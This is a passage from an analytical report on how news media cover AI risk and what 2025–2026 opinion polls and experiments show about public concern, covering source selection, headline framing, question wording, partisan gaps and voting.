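Vague warnings seem to have become more common since the release of ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), which used software to detect language related to danger, found it in 37.7% of articles before the release and 44.8% afterwards. Unexplained references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" also became more frequent. The software's measure is crude, since the word "problem" accounted for 82% of the matches in one of its categories.

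Most research papers get no news coverage. A reporter has to persuade an editor that a story belongs in today's news, and a famous name, a quarrel, a striking number or a resignation makes that easier. Jacob Coxon wasn't famous, but his story included a resignation and an accusation against a well-known employer.

Fame seems to bring AI leaders more news coverage than alarming statements do. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, which summarises a study of 12,000 articles from 2025, reports that Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27%, Jensen Huang 13% and Dario Amodei 4%. Amodei's frightening statements should have earned him a larger share if such statements were the surest way into the news. ChatGPT's popularity probably explains much of Altman's lead. Carma sells media measurement, so it has an interest in making such rankings sound important.

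### Whom reporters call

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked for commercial technology companies, and the rest came from governments, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Various articles called people from the industry "AI experts", while one called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Reporters usually presented outsiders as skeptics, which can make a tech employee's opinion look like neutral knowledge and a professor's look like an objection.

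Her figures cover one newspaper for three months and don't show what the quoted people thought. Evan Hubinger, who is known for warning about AI risks, would count as an industry voice, as would Jensen Huang, who is known for playing them down. Heavy reliance on the industry could therefore produce frightening or soothing coverage, depending on which employees reporters called.

Indexing theory offers one explanation for such choices. The political scientist Lance Bennett proposed in 1990 that journalists tend to limit the range of opinion in their stories to the range they find among officials and other powerful people. If both main parties support a war, its opponents hardly appear in the news. Once a few senators turn against it, reporters start to cover arguments that protesters have been making for months. Journalists have sensible reasons for this. Powerful people's opinions affect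 what will happen, and a reporter who quotes them is less likely to be accused of promoting her own views.

AI coverage in autumn 2026 fits the theory of indexing quite well. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes the danger that AI could evade human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" but now a more pressing concern. It supports this by noting that even the leaders of frontier AI companies want a slowdown. It doesn't mention the break-in at Hugging Face, which was better evidence about the systems themselves. However, a short report on a poll has little room for technical evidence, so this is only an illustration of indexing.

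Indexing could also make a risk disappear from the news. Policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025, and the theory predicts that coverage of it would then fall, whether or not the danger had shrunk. The largest content analyses (systematic counts of what articles contain) stop in October 2024, so they can't be used to test this prediction.

Unlike news stories, opinion pages let outsiders submit articles without waiting for a reporter to call. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces published between 2000 and October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Three researchers divided the pieces among themselves and judged that the main argument concerned a long-term risk in 11, a short-term risk in 31 and no risk in 32.

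Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 pieces and campaigning or charitable organisations wrote 10, but none of these 24 was mainly about long-term risk. Computer scientists didn't write about it either, preferring short-term risks such as bias. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces on long-term risk. The sample is small, and the study doesn't report how often two readers would have agreed on how to classify a piece, but the counts suggest how much a national debate about existential risk can depend on a few persistent people.

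### Which risks get the most coverage

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced agenda-setting theory in 1972, arguing that news influences which subjects people think about more than what they think about them. Under this theory, a newspaper that runs thirty articles on deepfakes and one on loss of control may make deepfakes seem more important, even if all thirty articles are calm. Bruinsma and colleagues cite Swedish research in which heavily covered issues came to seem more important to the public over time, but issues with little coverage did not. Other researchers think traditional news has less influence now because people can choose channels that match their existing interests.

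*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is one of the largest counts of AI risks in the news. The researchers collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find those that reported negative effects of AI. This left 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 negative effects into categories by hand, and GPT-4o then sorted the rest.

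Societal risks, such as job losses and manipulated elections, appeared in 50.6% of the articles. Risks to legal rights, including privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%, existential risks in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%. The 7.2% that mentioned existential risks from AI amount to about 1,180 articles, fewer than 3% of the 42,853 articles about AI that the team had downloaded.

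These figures give little support to critics' claim that talk of extinction crowds out immediate harms, at least for coverage up to late 2024. But the count gives a passing sentence the same weight as a whole article. A few prominent stories about extinction could affect readers or politicians more than hundreds of brief reports on fraud.

The percentages are also rough. Paywalls and missing pages prevented the team from downloading about three quarters of the articles it wanted. GPT-4o's categories often differed from those people chose, with an agreement score of 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement. However, the researchers reported results only for the six categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the examples.

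*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, obtained a much better score, 0.90, using simpler categories and 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. It combined socioeconomic and environmental risks into one category, which appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles, 37.3% of the American ones and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Judging by the 1.9% in the larger study, the environment contributed very little to these figures. Its share has probably grown since then. In October 2026, the Associated Press described data centres as prominent in major American political races.

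Allaham and colleagues also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. The table shows the share of each group's articles that mentioned each of four kinds of risk.

| Kind of risk | Left-biased outlets | Right-biased outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
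| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-biased outlets wrote about discrimination more often than left-biased ones, but the two groups covered different kinds. Some of the articles in right-biased outlets were about chatbots whose answers disadvantage conservatives, or about Google's Gemini portraying America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-biased outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that reject applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. In stories about misuse, right-biased outlets feared that the government would use AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-biased outlets feared that somebody would use it to "push far-right agenda on social media".

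Readers of the two kinds of outlet could therefore agree that AI discriminates and mean nearly opposite things. The researchers gave examples of such wording without counting them, and had only about 460 articles from right-biased outlets, so it is hard to know how common the wording is. They also asked GPT-4o to summarise the negative effects rather than quote the articles, so some of the politicised phrases may come from the model and not the journalists.

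Both left-biased and right-biased outlets cover existential risk. In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues found it in 9.1% of articles from right-biased outlets and 6.8% of those from left-biased ones. The classifier made so many mistakes that a gap of about two points is weak evidence that the right worries more. But the presence of such coverage in right-biased outlets counts against the idea that only left-wing journalists have spread fear of extinction.

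### Hopeful stories and company announcements

Optimistic scenarios often reach the news as part of a product launch. In 2018, *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. The Reuters Institute's announcement of the results, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, reports that nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. The products ranged from running shoes to brain preservation. About a third of the sources came from the industry, six times as many as from government, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

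These articles often presented AI as the solution to problems ranging from cancer to coffee delivery, and journalists rarely asked whether something else would solve them better. Brennen, the lead researcher, mentioned that newspapers had been cutting specialist reporting on science and technology. A hurried general reporter can take a date, an executive's quotation and a claim from a company announcement, but checking the claim might take a week and require an expert she doesn't know.

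These results describe one country several years before ChatGPT, but later research has mostly found the same tendency. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review of 30 published studies that found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" of AI. In Canada, researchers found that news outlets treated AI more as a business subject than a scientific one and quoted very few critics. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026), a study of 208 articles from three leading American newspapers, describes news outlets as monitors of hype that can also contribute to it.

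In a more recent study, the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), coders manually classified 498 articles, rating 47% as positive and 32% as neutral. The sample covered AI in companies, and such articles are more likely to be positive than articles about AI in war or policing, so the result can't be generalized to all Danish coverage.

Some warnings are also company announcements, such as Amodei's essay of September 2026. But a reporter covering a warning can easily find someone with a reason to dispute it, such as a chip seller or a politician who opposes regulation. Fewer people have a reason to argue publicly that a new product will be only moderately useful. A forecast that AI will cure most diseases may therefore appear without anyone quoted disputing it, although readers today can't check it any more than they can check a forecast of extinction.

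### One poll under several headlines

The Politico poll of September 2026 lets readers compare headlines with the answers behind them. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% of the American respondents called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate, for a total of 63%. Another 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent.

Landymore's article for Futurism was headlined "The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI". But the poll asked how large people thought the risk was, and someone can call a risk moderate without being terrified of it, as many people do with car accidents. Even if everyone who answered "significant" or "almost certain" was terrified, that would be 37%, well short of a majority. The word "now" also implies that opinion has changed, which a single poll can't show.

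The Blaze's headline, that most people "think AI could do this to humanity", was accurate, but readers had to open the article to learn what "this" was. Anadolu, a Turkish news agency, was the most literal, and its report in The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), also gave the sample size, dates and margin of error. Its subheading was less careful, attributing a warning of "moderate risk" to about two thirds of respondents, though most of that group had chosen one of the two stronger answers.

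Landymore's Futurism article had the least accurate headline of the three, but it was the only one to mention the 22% who saw little or no risk. The Blaze and Anadolu listed only the three answers that expressed worry. A reader who got past the headline would therefore have learned more about the range of opinion from Futurism than from Anadolu, despite Anadolu's careful wording.

Other outlets changed the result in rewording it. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* kept the correct figure but introduced the word "fear". Kommersant reported in Russian that 63% of Americans believe in the likelihood of an AI apocalypse. In Turkish, Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reported that a third of respondents had called the risk moderate, when 26% had. It also reported that 70% of Kamala Harris's voters rated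 the risk as moderate, but that figure included those who rated it higher.

Common Dreams is progressive and The Blaze is conservative, but both led with the threat to humanity, so the outlets' politics don't explain these differences. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* warned against treating the poll's majority opinion on this question as a guide to reality, and The Blaze gave a similar warning.

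### Doom, salvation and the middle

Many people suspect that news coverage favours predictions of catastrophe or salvation over more moderate ones. A forecast that AI will make offices somewhat more efficient and some jobs somewhat worse is hard to turn into a headline. Nielsen describes early research on British headlines about generative AI, which ranged from hopes that it would solve society's problems to warnings of "imminent and systemic dangers". Barakat found stories of heroes and villains in the New York Times, such as Anthropic against OpenAI and humans against machines.

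Pollsters also write headlines for their findings. The press release for Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with the 73% of respondents who were concerned about a threat to human survival. But in the same release, Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. A reporter short on time would probably have used the 73% figure.

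But some editors do emphasize moderate views. In the week of the Politico poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) appeared under a headline about Americans who want to slow AI development but not stop it. Existential risk was also rare in the large content analysis, and 32 of the 74 Swedish opinion pieces made no argument about risk. If news coverage favors doom, it does so more through how editors present certain stories than through how many of those stories they publish.

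Measuring the bias properly would require comparing the predictions in the news with those that researchers make. Suppose 10 of 100 researchers expect disaster, 10 expect utopia and 80 expect something in between. If half of the predictions in newspapers come from the 20 who expect disaster or utopia, those researchers are quoted, on average, four times as often as the other 80. Existing content analyses can't provide this comparison because they record topics or tone, not what each quoted person predicts.

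Reporters can also make moderate views look extreme by sorting people into camps. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate implies that disaster probably won't happen, but in a debate between "doomers" and "optimists" he will appear as a doomer, next to Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks disaster is almost certain.

### Balance when experts are not evenly divided

Reporters often try to be fair by quoting one person from each side. This misleads readers when nearly all the experts agree. For years, some news reports on climate change gave about equal space to a scientist and to someone who denied human influence on the climate, which made a broad scientific consensus look like an open dispute.

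The AI Impacts surveys found that researchers disagree widely about the size of the risk from AI, so an article that quotes one worried researcher and one unworried researcher represents the field fairly well on that question. An article that quotes one person who is nearly certain of extinction and another who says the risk is zero does not represent the field well, because most researchers reject both positions.

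None of the content analyses recorded how often journalists pair experts in this way, so there is hardly any evidence of false balance in coverage of AI. Some evidence suggests that news articles contain too little disagreement. British reporters relayed company announcements in 2018, for example, and critics were missing from Canadian coverage.

Balancing warnings about AI with politicians' objections may be a greater danger now. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times follows the company leaders' calls for a slowdown with President Trump's objection that it would give China an advantage. That is an argument about policy, and whether he is right about China doesn't depend on how likely loss of control is. But a hurried reader may think he and the company leaders disagree about whether AI is dangerous. If the indexing hypothesis is right, this confusion will be common, because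 reporters looking for the other side of a scientific claim will tend to find it among politicians.

Researchers could check the September 2026 coverage for false balance by listing every expert quoted about extinction, finding any probability each had published, and comparing the list with the survey results. Reporters could help readers more immediately by adding a sentence on how widely other researchers share a view they quote.

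## What opinion polls measure and what they found

Pollsters measure how the public reacts to this coverage, and politicians and researchers read the results before deciding what they can safely say. Polls taken in September 2026 could support the claim that 17%, 37%, 63% or 73% of Americans think AI threatens humanity. All four figures are accurate, but the pollsters asked different questions, so a person with the same views could count as worried in one poll and not in another.

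### Why the figures on extinction differ

In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans said there was at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but only 37% chose a stronger word than "moderate". Counting those who chose "moderate" as worried is a judgment call, because one respondent may use the word for a 2% risk and another for a 30% risk.

Quinnipiac University asked instead how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In its poll, released on 30 September, 73% were concerned, 38% very and 35% somewhat. People can be very concerned about something they think is extremely unlikely, as a parent might be about her child drowning. "Threaten" is also weaker than "destroy", since humanity could survive a threat.

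The polls also differ in how many people took no side. About 15% of Politico's respondents didn't know how large the risk was, but only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Among those who gave an opinion, 74% were on the worried side in both polls (63 out of 85 and 73 out of 98). The match is partly luck, since the questions were so different, but the "don't know" answers alone could account for the ten-point gap.

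Stronger wording produces lower figures. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post, in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. In *NEW POLL*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. In a March YouGov poll, 41% were concerned about "a technology" causing the end of the human race. Anyone worried that AI will do so should logically have been worried here too, since AI is a technology, but the question didn't bring AI to mind and was asked before the summer's break-in.

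| Poll (2026) | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| The Argument (Jain), May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | The risk of extinction from AI is high | 33% |
| Politico, September | The risk is at least significant | 37% |
| YouGov, March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
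| Politico, September | The risk is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Even people who give the stronger answers may not hold them with much conviction. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons and 25% said it of an alien invasion. That 25% presumably weren't preparing for an invasion, so the order in which people rank dangers is probably more informative than the percentage for any one of them.

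Two September polls found more concern about people using AI to cause harm than about AI causing harm on its own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most people worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, and even more worried about people using it to harm others. A person can have both worries, so this ranking is compatible with the 73%.

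### Pausing, slowing and stopping

A Politico poll reported by Irtafax (2026) gave people two positions on AI development. One was that AI is already good enough and further development needs to pause to reduce the risks. The other was that work on more powerful models should continue because of its significant benefits. Americans preferred the pause by 48% to 31%, and the rest didn't know. The first position combines two opinions, so someone who finds current AI disappointing but fears future AI could support a pause only by also agreeing that AI is already good enough.

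Reuters and Ipsos asked whether slowing down AI development would be a good or bad thing. The Straits Times reports that 55% said good, 13% said bad, and the remaining third weren't sure or didn't answer. Opposition was less than half as large as in Politico's poll, but Politico asked about pausing, which is a stronger step than slowing, and its respondents had just read that continued development would bring significant benefits.

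Support for stopping AI development also depends on the kind of stop a poll describes. Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do. 30% of respondents said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News reported that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. These results are consistent if most of Quinnipiac's 30% had a temporary stop in mind.

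A large majority of Americans therefore seem to want slower AI development, but it is much less clear what they would give up for it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". People who already want AI to slow down would give up nothing by accepting that condition. A better question would include a loss that people care about, such as waiting longer for new medicines.

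Falling behind China is the drawback that pollsters mention most often. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% to stay ahead of the world. Yet most respondents to the CBS poll said the country must develop AI faster than China. People may want both and choose safety when they have to pick one. Respondents to a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, rated each aim separately. About 8 in 10 considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

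Polls with similar questions get similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 31% of adults in a late-September AP-NORC poll approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. Two weeks later, a poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos found 30%. Both polls used panels recruited by random sampling. Their agreement is a good sign that the much larger differences between polls on extinction and pausing AI come mainly from the questions rather than the samples.

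### Polls by groups with a cause

Some of the most quoted figures come from organisations that want stricter rules. Support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered, as the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows. The institute, which advocates regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and asked them to choose between pairs of policies. When the choice was between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative to the ban was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

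A campaigner could therefore report that 63% of voters want to ban more powerful AI, and an opponent could report that only 21% do, using the same survey. The institute published both results and interpreted the 63% as a rejection of having no rules. Support for a local ban on data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems would have to follow safety rules.

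Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator sets rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Respondents judged the bill as a whole, so the 68% doesn't show how much support the pause or the ban would have on its own.

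The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, found that just under two thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. That is well above Politico's 48%, even though Politico's poll came after much more frightening news.

Quinnipiac, which has no obvious stake in AI policy, found 86% support for independent safety standards, higher than most of the AI Policy Institute's figures. The sponsors of these polls are therefore not a good reason to dismiss them. A sponsor's influence is more likely to show in which questions it asks and which answer it puts in the press release.

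### Agreement and good impressions

Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads to them, which is called agreement bias or acquiescence. The AI Policy Institute's most lopsided results came from agree-or-disagree questions. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. If 20 of those 86 percentage points came from people who would have agreed with anything, removing them would still leave 66 against 6, so agreement bias of that size couldn't account for the majority, though it could exaggerate it.

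The statement itself is a bigger problem, because few people would oppose an off switch when they aren't told what it might cost or whether anyone knows how to build one. The institute's support-or-oppose questions about specific measures produced lower figures, such as 71% for mandatory safety testing before release and 59% for national-security testing. A pollster could measure agreement bias directly by giving half the sample the opposite statement, that a guaranteed off switch is unnecessary, and checking whether the answers mirror each other.

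Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. The direction of its effect on answers about AI is unclear. In 2023, a person who told an interviewer that computers might kill everyone risked sounding like a science fiction fan. By late September 2026, the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace, and someone who laughed at the danger might have felt foolish instead. Part of any rise in reported fear could therefore come from people who were already afraid and had become more willing to admit it. Online surveys reduce this pressure because respondents don't have to speak to anyone.

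None of these polls measured the bias, although pollsters can do so with a list experiment. They give half of the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half gets the same four plus a fifth, such as "AI will probably wipe out humanity". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 30% of people agree with the fifth, though no individual has revealed their answer. If only 20% agree when asked openly, about 10% of people are hiding their view.

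### Hopes

People who fear AI often also expect to benefit from it. CBS News found that most Americans think AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and that more workers expected it to make their jobs easier than harder. In the October poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos, 50% said AI was good for them personally, but 42% said it was good for society.

The public looks much gloomier in the same October poll when asked about specific benefits. Just 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, 20% that it would make people more productive and 13% that it would create many new jobs. But the published account doesn't list medicine, where Americans seem most hopeful. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), summarising its April 2025 poll, quoted a computer scientist who said that most people saw promise in medical innovation but were wary of AI in daily life. A pollster's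 choice of benefits can therefore make the public look more or less optimistic.

Poll results also depend on how many answers people can choose from. In September, Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, while half chose neither. In October, 57% told Ipsos that AI was bad for society and 42% that it was good, with hardly anyone in between. Most people with mixed feelings apparently picked a side when the question gave them little alternative, since Americans can't have become both much more positive and much more negative in three weeks.

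Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public. The Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 17% of the public. About half of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. The experts understand the technology better, but their careers also tend to benefit from it. The gap concerns AI's overall effect and doesn't show that experts think extinction is less likely than the public does, because nobody has asked large samples of both groups for a probability in the same words.

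Much of the public's pessimism about AI is linked to worry about jobs. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, describe growing concern about AI among Americans in general and worry among young adults that it will take jobs.

Polls conflict, however, on how concern about AI varies with age. In the ABC poll, people under 30 were more likely than older people to call AI bad for society (65%, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over). In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern was lowest among voters aged 18 to 34 (41%) and highest among those over 65 (73%). The institute used an opt-in panel of people who volunteer to answer surveys, often for small rewards. Young volunteers who are also likely to vote may differ from other young people.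 The institute also asked a different question, whether people were more excited or more concerned. Until someone puts the same question to both kinds of sample, the ABC result deserves more weight because its panel was randomly sampled.

### The same questions in six countries

Politico's pollsters asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. In each of these countries and the United States, between 55% and 65% of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Irtafax, while 22% to 33% thought the risk very low or nonexistent. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and between 31% and 40% in each country preferred to continue.

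Americans stood out mainly in how many thought humanity would almost certainly be destroyed. The American figure was 17%, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries, so the other five must have averaged about 11%. On pausing, the United States was in the middle. Its 48% can't be reliably distinguished from Britain's 51%, since each figure could be off by about two points, but the difference between Britain and Germany is probably real.

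Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, says that panic about AI began in Silicon Valley and has spread across the West. The poll it reports can't show that spread because it has no earlier figures for comparison, and Europeans may have felt the same in the spring. Digi24 also reports that majorities in several countries would accept falling behind other nations if that meant a safer approach to AI. Falling behind is easier to accept in a country with few leading AI companies to lose. Nearly half of Trump voters thought the United States shouldn't fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

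### How much the September news changed

News of Jacob Coxon's resignation and the executives' calls for a slower pace reached most of the public. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown. If one wave of news could transform opinion, the polls that followed should have shown a change.

The available comparisons show only small changes. The share of Americans who told Reuters and Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin of error for the change is about 4 points, so the 3-point rise could be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share little changed since March.

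Polls also found strong support for restrictions before the wave. The AI Policy Institute ran its survey in June. Data for Progress published its results the day after Coxon resigned, so it must have done most or all of its interviews before his resignation.

August is a poor baseline for the whole summer because Americans could have read about the break-in at Hugging Face by then. Both of the repeated questions also concern AI's general effects, so someone who already thought AI harmful because of deepfakes may have started to fear extinction too without changing her answer. A YouGov survey for The Economist from 18 to 21 September appeared under the title *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. Specific fears may well have risen faster than the general measures. Checking this would require asking similar samples the same extinction question in early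 and late September.

Longer-term trends are also mixed. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024.

### A widening gap between left and right

The clearest long-term change is that liberals have become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI wiping out the human race. In September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

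A belief becomes a mark of political identity when people adopt it partly because their side holds it. President Trump has called the warnings a hoax, and Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, so a voter who knows nothing about AI could now guess which answer her party prefers. In YouGov polls taken three years apart, concern rose among liberals and barely moved among conservatives. If conservatives were simply taking their view from Trump, their concern should have fallen. He could still have kept them from becoming more worried, but two polls can't show whether he did.

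Other polls from 2026 give very different impressions of how divided Americans are. In the table, "left" means liberals, Democrats or Harris voters, and "right" means conservatives, Republicans or Trump voters.

| Poll (2026) | Answer | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, September | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
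| YouGov, September | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | High risk of extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Politico, September | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Data for Progress, September | Support the Sanders–Casar bill | 72% | 63% | 9 |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Politico, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 |

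The partisan gap is small on questions where almost everyone agrees, such as the off switch. According to The Blaze, Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to call destruction almost certain, but 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters chose the next answer down, a significant risk. Part of YouGov's gap comes from comparing liberals with conservatives, because comparing Democrats with Republicans would include moderates in both parties and narrow the difference.

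Two other sources found little or no political divide. CBS News said in September that views of AI didn't closely follow partisanship. In a study by Clearer Thinking, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, and demographic characteristics together explained only 8% of the differences between people. That study combined 16 concerns, including discrimination and the suffering of AI systems, so liberals and conservatives could worry about different items and still get similar totals.

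The polls suggest that Republicans and Democrats are starting to disagree about how serious the danger is, but not yet about most of the proposed remedies. A majority of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and 54% of Republicans told Ipsos that the federal government was doing too little to regulate it. Voters don't seem to see AI as either party's issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In the ABC poll, the parties were tied in April and the Democrats led by 26% to 19% in October, but about half still trusted neither party.

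### Concern and votes

Few people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction treat AI as a leading political issue. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Although 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

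These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and gave AI a high priority. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction gave AI a high priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these percentages approximate, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter prioritized AI.

The poll's title overstates the result by saying these voters "don't care". A question about the top two issues can't distinguish someone who ranks AI third from someone who never thinks about it, and a person afraid of losing her job to AI may have chosen the economy. Others may feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who mentioned *The Terminator* to the Associated Press, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." The Future of Life Institute found that a majority of Americans expected someone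 to develop superhuman AI. A voter who considers superhuman AI inevitable and trusts neither party to handle it has little reason to base her vote on it. The simplest explanation, though, is that many people said "likely" without giving it much thought.

The survey took place before the break-in and the September warnings, so AI may have become more salient since. The midterm elections of 3 November offer some evidence, though mostly about data centres. In CBS News's exit poll (2026), voters named the economy as the most important issue, followed by the state of democracy. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Voters can call any number of issues a major factor but name only one as the most important, so the two results are compatible, like the answers to the open and closed questions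 in the surveys of researchers.

Opposition to a local data centre is weak evidence of fear of extinction. Earlier CBS polling traced this opposition to worries about the environment and local resources, which would exist even if AI posed no threat to life. But politicians can connect opposition to data centres with fear of AI catastrophe. William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly by appealing to fears about data centres. In September, he called for a pause on data centres and AI models, saying that even a 5% chance of disasters such as the release of a bioweapon was too great.

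Candidates who campaigned against data centres won important races, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio's Senate election and Gina Hinojosa in the election for governor of Texas. But Democrats did well across the country, so Brown and Hinojosa might have won without the issue. Most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted mostly for Republican candidates.

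## Experiments on how risk messages change public concern

Experiments can measure how a warning affects people by giving randomly assigned groups different messages and comparing their answers afterwards. Polls can't show this effect, because someone who fears extinction may have become afraid after reading a newspaper, or may read about AI because she was already afraid.

Experiments can also test the common complaint that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms. The 2023 Nature editorial made this complaint, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Washington Post article from a week later in which critics accused worried students and researchers of obsessing over one catastrophe to the exclusion of others. The complaint could mean that a person who hears about extinction worries less about biased hiring software. It could also mean that foundations and legislatures spend less money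 and time on that problem, even if nobody's worries have changed.

### Reading about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect individuals. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

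One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

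The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating, compared with no headlines.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
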